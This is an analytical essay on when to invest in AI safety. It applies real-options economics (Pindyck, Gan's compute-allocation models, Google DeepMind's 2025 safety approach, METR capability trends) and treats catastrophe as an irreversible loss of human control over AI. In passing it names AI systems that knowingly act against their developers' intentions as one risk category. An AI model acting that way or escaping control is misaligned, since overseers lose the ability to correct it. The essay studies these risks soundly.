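Suppose full deployment costs 100. The technology would earn the business 50 this year and, as AI improves, either 80 or 140 next year with equal probability. A system installed now would capture only a fifth of next year's improvement. Ignoring discounting, deploying now is worth 12. Waiting a year and deploying only if the technology would earn 140 is worth 20. Running a pilot in the meantime, which costs 10 and teaches the business to earn a quarter more from next year's technology, raises the value of waiting to 27.5.

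The pilot's advantage is that it gives the business skills it could not acquire by waiting. Tewari finds that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the business learns exceeds the pilot's cost. He also finds that faster progress in AI can make a business more reluctant to deploy now, if the system it installs would soon be out of date.

An AI developer could apply the same reasoning to safety research. A method that works only on today's models may be a poor investment, while experienced researchers and good testing tools should remain useful when the models change. A government could likewise hire technical staff and collect incident reports before it decides on detailed rules. This is close to what *Radical Optionality* recommends, and it would also provide the detection Rinehart wants.

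Adner and Levinthal (2004) cautioned that not every series of decisions is a real option. In Tewari's summary of their test, the holder of an option needs a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision still to make. A small safety team gives a developer a credible right to do more only if the company could expand it or hold back a product because of the team's findings. Managers have a meaningful decision still to make only if they have settled when they will review the evidence and what would change their minds, because otherwise they can describe any amount of neglect as keeping their options open.

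The limit on losses is the hardest condition to meet. In Tewari's model, a business that runs a pilot risks only the cost of the pilot and some forgone profit. A developer that has a small safety team and keeps deploying more capable systems risks the team's known cost plus the harm that a larger team would have prevented, and its safety budget does not limit that harm.

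## When harm cannot be undone

GLL can afford to wait because it survives a bad first month and can still hire the consultants in the second. Some harms leave no second chance. A company can go bankrupt, a species can die out, and people who lose control of a powerful AI system may never regain it. The objection to waiting in such cases has four premises:

1. The harm could happen during the wait.
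2. No later investment could repair it.
3. Protection bought now would make it less likely.
4. The expected harm avoided is worth more than the wait would save.

If all four premises are true, a firm should invest now, however much it would learn by waiting. The second premise gets most of the attention, but it is not enough on its own to justify investing now, because the money spent on protection may be as hard to recover as the harm is to repair.

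### Irreversible spending and irreversible harm

Environmental economists studied this problem long before anyone applied the analysis to computers. A power station has a reason to wait before installing equipment to clean its smoke, because it cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. But a lake or forest may never recover from the pollution, which is a reason to act. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, observes that these two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions". He traces the argument for early protection to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974).

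In his example, a government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year, either now or after waiting ten years to decide. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of harm a year. In ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and 2 per cent of the pollution disappears each year. Acting now has a net present value of $500 million, but waiting is worth $87 million more. If only 1 per cent of the pollution disappears each year, acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

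Pindyck attributes this reversal to the greater irreversibility of the damage. But pollution that lasts longer also does more total harm, and in this simple model the rate of decay affects the decision only through that total. A government facing short-lived pollution that did the same total harm should act just as soon.

Whether the spending can be reversed also matters. If the government could cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90 per cent of its cost, it should act now even with the faster decay. GLL's refund clause had the same effect.

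If the future harm per ton will be either nothing or $40, the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million, even though the average is still $20 and the bad outcome is worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". A government that waits will still adopt the policy if the news is bad, so waiting changes its decision only if the news is good. This reasoning holds only if the government can still act when the bad news arrives, and after a catastrophe it may be too late.

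Pindyck also solved a model in which the government can act at any time and the pollution never disappears. With his main figures, the government should still wait until the benefits of acting are more than twice the cost. Sims, an environmental economist, notes that in such research irreversible spending often has a larger effect than irreversible damage. Sims has also re-examined the result for damage that begins at an avoidable tipping point.

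### A ruinous first month

Gordon and colleagues' example contains no catastrophe. The following variation is not theirs, but it keeps their figures. Suppose that in the high-savings case a ruinous event happens in the first month with probability *r*, unless GLL has already hired the consultants. The event costs GLL an amount *L* and ends any chance to invest later. Hiring now prevents it and is still worth $440,000, while waiting is worth

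0.5 × [(1 − *r*) × $1,200,000 − *r* × *L*]

Waiting is therefore worse than hiring now once

*r* > $320,000 / ($1,200,000 + *L*)

| Cost of the ruinous event (*L*) | Probability above which GLL should hire now |
|---|---|
| $0 | 26.7% |
| $1 million | 14.5% |
| $10 million | 2.9% |
| $100 million | 0.32% |
| $1 billion | 0.03% |

Waiting can fail because the event does damage or because it deprives GLL of the gain from hiring later. In the top row the event does no damage, but GLL still loses the $1.2 million it would have gained by hiring in the second month. When *L* is $100 million, damage makes up almost 99 per cent of the loss, and a risk of one in 300 is enough to justify hiring at once.

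The company in GLL's example also learns very little about *r* from the month of waiting. It would need almost 80 uneventful years to rule out a monthly risk of 0.32 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A firm can sometimes learn from another firm's ruin, as the members of an information-sharing group do, but nobody could learn in time from a catastrophe that affected everyone.

### How well today's protection works

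The table also shows a weakness in the objection. As *L* grows, the probability needed to justify hiring falls towards zero, so a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any precaution. GLL needs some reason to believe that the risk is real and that these consultants would reduce it.

Suppose they would stop only one ruinous event in ten. With *L* at $100 million, GLL should then hire immediately only if the probability of ruin is above about 3.5 per cent. If they would stop one in a hundred, GLL should wait however likely ruin is, because the fee exceeds the value of the small reduction in risk.

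This is a good reply to someone selling a particular safeguard, but a weaker one to someone who wants to pay for research, since research is how a developer would find a safeguard that works. A developer that waits for better methods also depends on somebody else to invent them.

Early measures can do harm as well as waste money. A company may build its tools and train its staff around one method, then keep using it after a better one appears. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns that premature safeguards and regulations often backfire. It cites the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying more dangerous. But regulators could judge airline safety from decades of flights and accidents, and they will have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

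### Which risks Google DeepMind defers

Shah and most of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and their April 2025 paper sets out the company's approach to safety. For many risks, they recommend "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for problems, and adds stricter safeguards against those that occur. This is close to GLL's approach.

Shah and colleagues reject this strategy for severe harms, by which they mean incidents that significantly harm humanity. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists could not test this by setting off a bomb, so they ruled it out by calculation. Such precautions have to begin before the evidence is clear, and Shah and colleagues accept that some of the work will prove unnecessary or even counterproductive.

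Even so, Google DeepMind's plan covers only the severe risks that could arise from capabilities researchers can already foresee, and the company defers the others until it has more evidence. The plan covers people who misuse AI, systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research by doing the work of human researchers. It defers the risks from systems that edit their own internal parameters, systems whose goals change as they reason, and superintelligence.

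The distinction fits real options reasoning. Research on a system that nobody can yet describe is likely to be wasted, and the information that would improve it is not yet available. But deferring a risk is safe only if the risk becomes visible early enough for researchers to respond. Shah and colleagues expect that it will, because AI capabilities have not usually jumped far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind them. They add that safety research must speed up alongside capability research.

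That second condition is harder to guarantee. Progress can be smooth relative to computing power and still be very fast in calendar time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that AI which improves AI could produce new dangers before researchers have developed any defence. They propose using AI to accelerate safety research too, but say it is hard to predict whether safety research or capabilities research will benefit more in the long run. Google DeepMind's deferral therefore depends partly on a question that its own researchers consider open.

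Deferring action on a risk also requires someone to keep checking on it. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged that changes in a model's goals were not an immediate concern, because models were too poor at learning new skills while in use. They recommended monitoring that ability.

### Whether to do safety research early or late

Safety research may be more productive later, because researchers will have more capable systems to study and to help them. But if the research waits, dangers that arise sooner will go unaddressed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

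The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75 per cent. The hazard is the monthly chance of catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from operating the current system and part from building a stronger one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both.

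In Gan's main plan, the company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research and does not advance its capabilities. It then follows the original development schedule twelve months late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than Gan assumes elsewhere. However, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

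Gan gives a simple formula for the value of pausing development for a short time, measured per month:

*v* = *mA* − *w*

Here *m* is roughly the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces all later hazard, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of continuing to operate the current system. A total hazard of 1.386 corresponds to the 75 per cent probability. With the company's usual share of safety research, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. Near the end, the current system is dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so from about month 16 a pause makes a catastrophe more likely.

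To find out when later research is better, Gan considers a milder twelve-month pause, in which customers keep their computing power and safety research replaces only capability research. He varies two assumptions: how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves, and how much of what researchers learn from early systems still applies to the final one.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
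|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a real difference only when research becomes much more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. If productivity is constant and knowledge lasts, waiting until month 9.2 does more harm, raising the risk from 15 per cent to about 24 under Gan's formulas. A company that does not know which case it is in therefore has good reason to start early.

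However, slowing development can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. Gan examines a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power and raises safety research to 25 per cent. When the safety research is useless, this rule adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk, because the company spends longer operating each dangerous system. This strengthens the reply about protection that barely works, at least against measures that also slow development.

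Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), separates safety spending from the speed of development. In it, the company can take the extra computing power for safety from its customers, so every new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the 18 months. If the company does more of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, it falls to 14 per cent.

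Early spending has two advantages in this model. Knowledge gained early reduces more of the future hazard, and customers lose less when computing power is diverted from them while the AI models are still relatively weak. The advice to spend early would reverse only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. But Gan assumes that safety progress depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the amount. If progress also grew with the amount, later research would benefit from the company's expanding supply of chips, and the case for early spending would be weaker.

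The percentages in both papers come from assumptions. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his figures as "judgments, not estimates". He cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. He also set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that stricter regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. He therefore assumes that safety research works, and his models can only help decide when to do it. They represent a rival as a fixed twelve-month limit on delay, whereas the rival in Tan's race model can deploy first.

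An earlier model reached a similar conclusion about money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, advised philanthropists to spend at least 5 per cent of their AI safety funds each year, and up to 35 per cent if AGI was likely by about 2030 and hard to make safe. If it was equally hard but likely only by about 2050, the best rate was roughly 5 or 6 per cent. They put the actual rate at 3 per cent at most. In their model, unspent money earned a return, and funders might also get a warning shortly before AGI arrived. The possibility of a warning raised the best rate of early spending, even though it seems like a good reason to save.

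Their percentages are now out of date. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation among the important funders, a month before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. They also assumed a single philanthropic fund of about $4 billion, while much of the decision now lies with companies that can redirect their own computing power. According to Anthropic figures cited by Gan, safety took up about 6 per cent of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. Cook and Corlouer's case for spending faster when AGI may be near holds up better, because AI has advanced quickly since 2022.

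### How long a wait can safely last

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original results, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate they grow eightfold in a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

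The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves, and it matters more for deciding how long to wait. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

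The faster models change, the sooner evidence about today's systems goes out of date. Gan's results show how much depends on the proportion of that evidence that still applies.

A model's time horizon on software tasks could grow eightfold without the model becoming eight times more likely to cause a catastrophe. METR's results are also less impressive for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

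Those weaknesses should only partly reassure a developer that is postponing safety work, because safety research includes designing tests of AI systems. If AI speeds up programming before it can design useful tests, capability research may gain more than safety research, and a developer that waits for AI to do its safety work will fall further behind.

Progress also appears to have accelerated inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

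If the central estimate is right, a company that reviews its safety spending once a year now sees as much progress between reviews as it used to see in two years. A developer that defers safety work would do better to set its next review for when its models reach a particular capability, because a fixed date may come too late.
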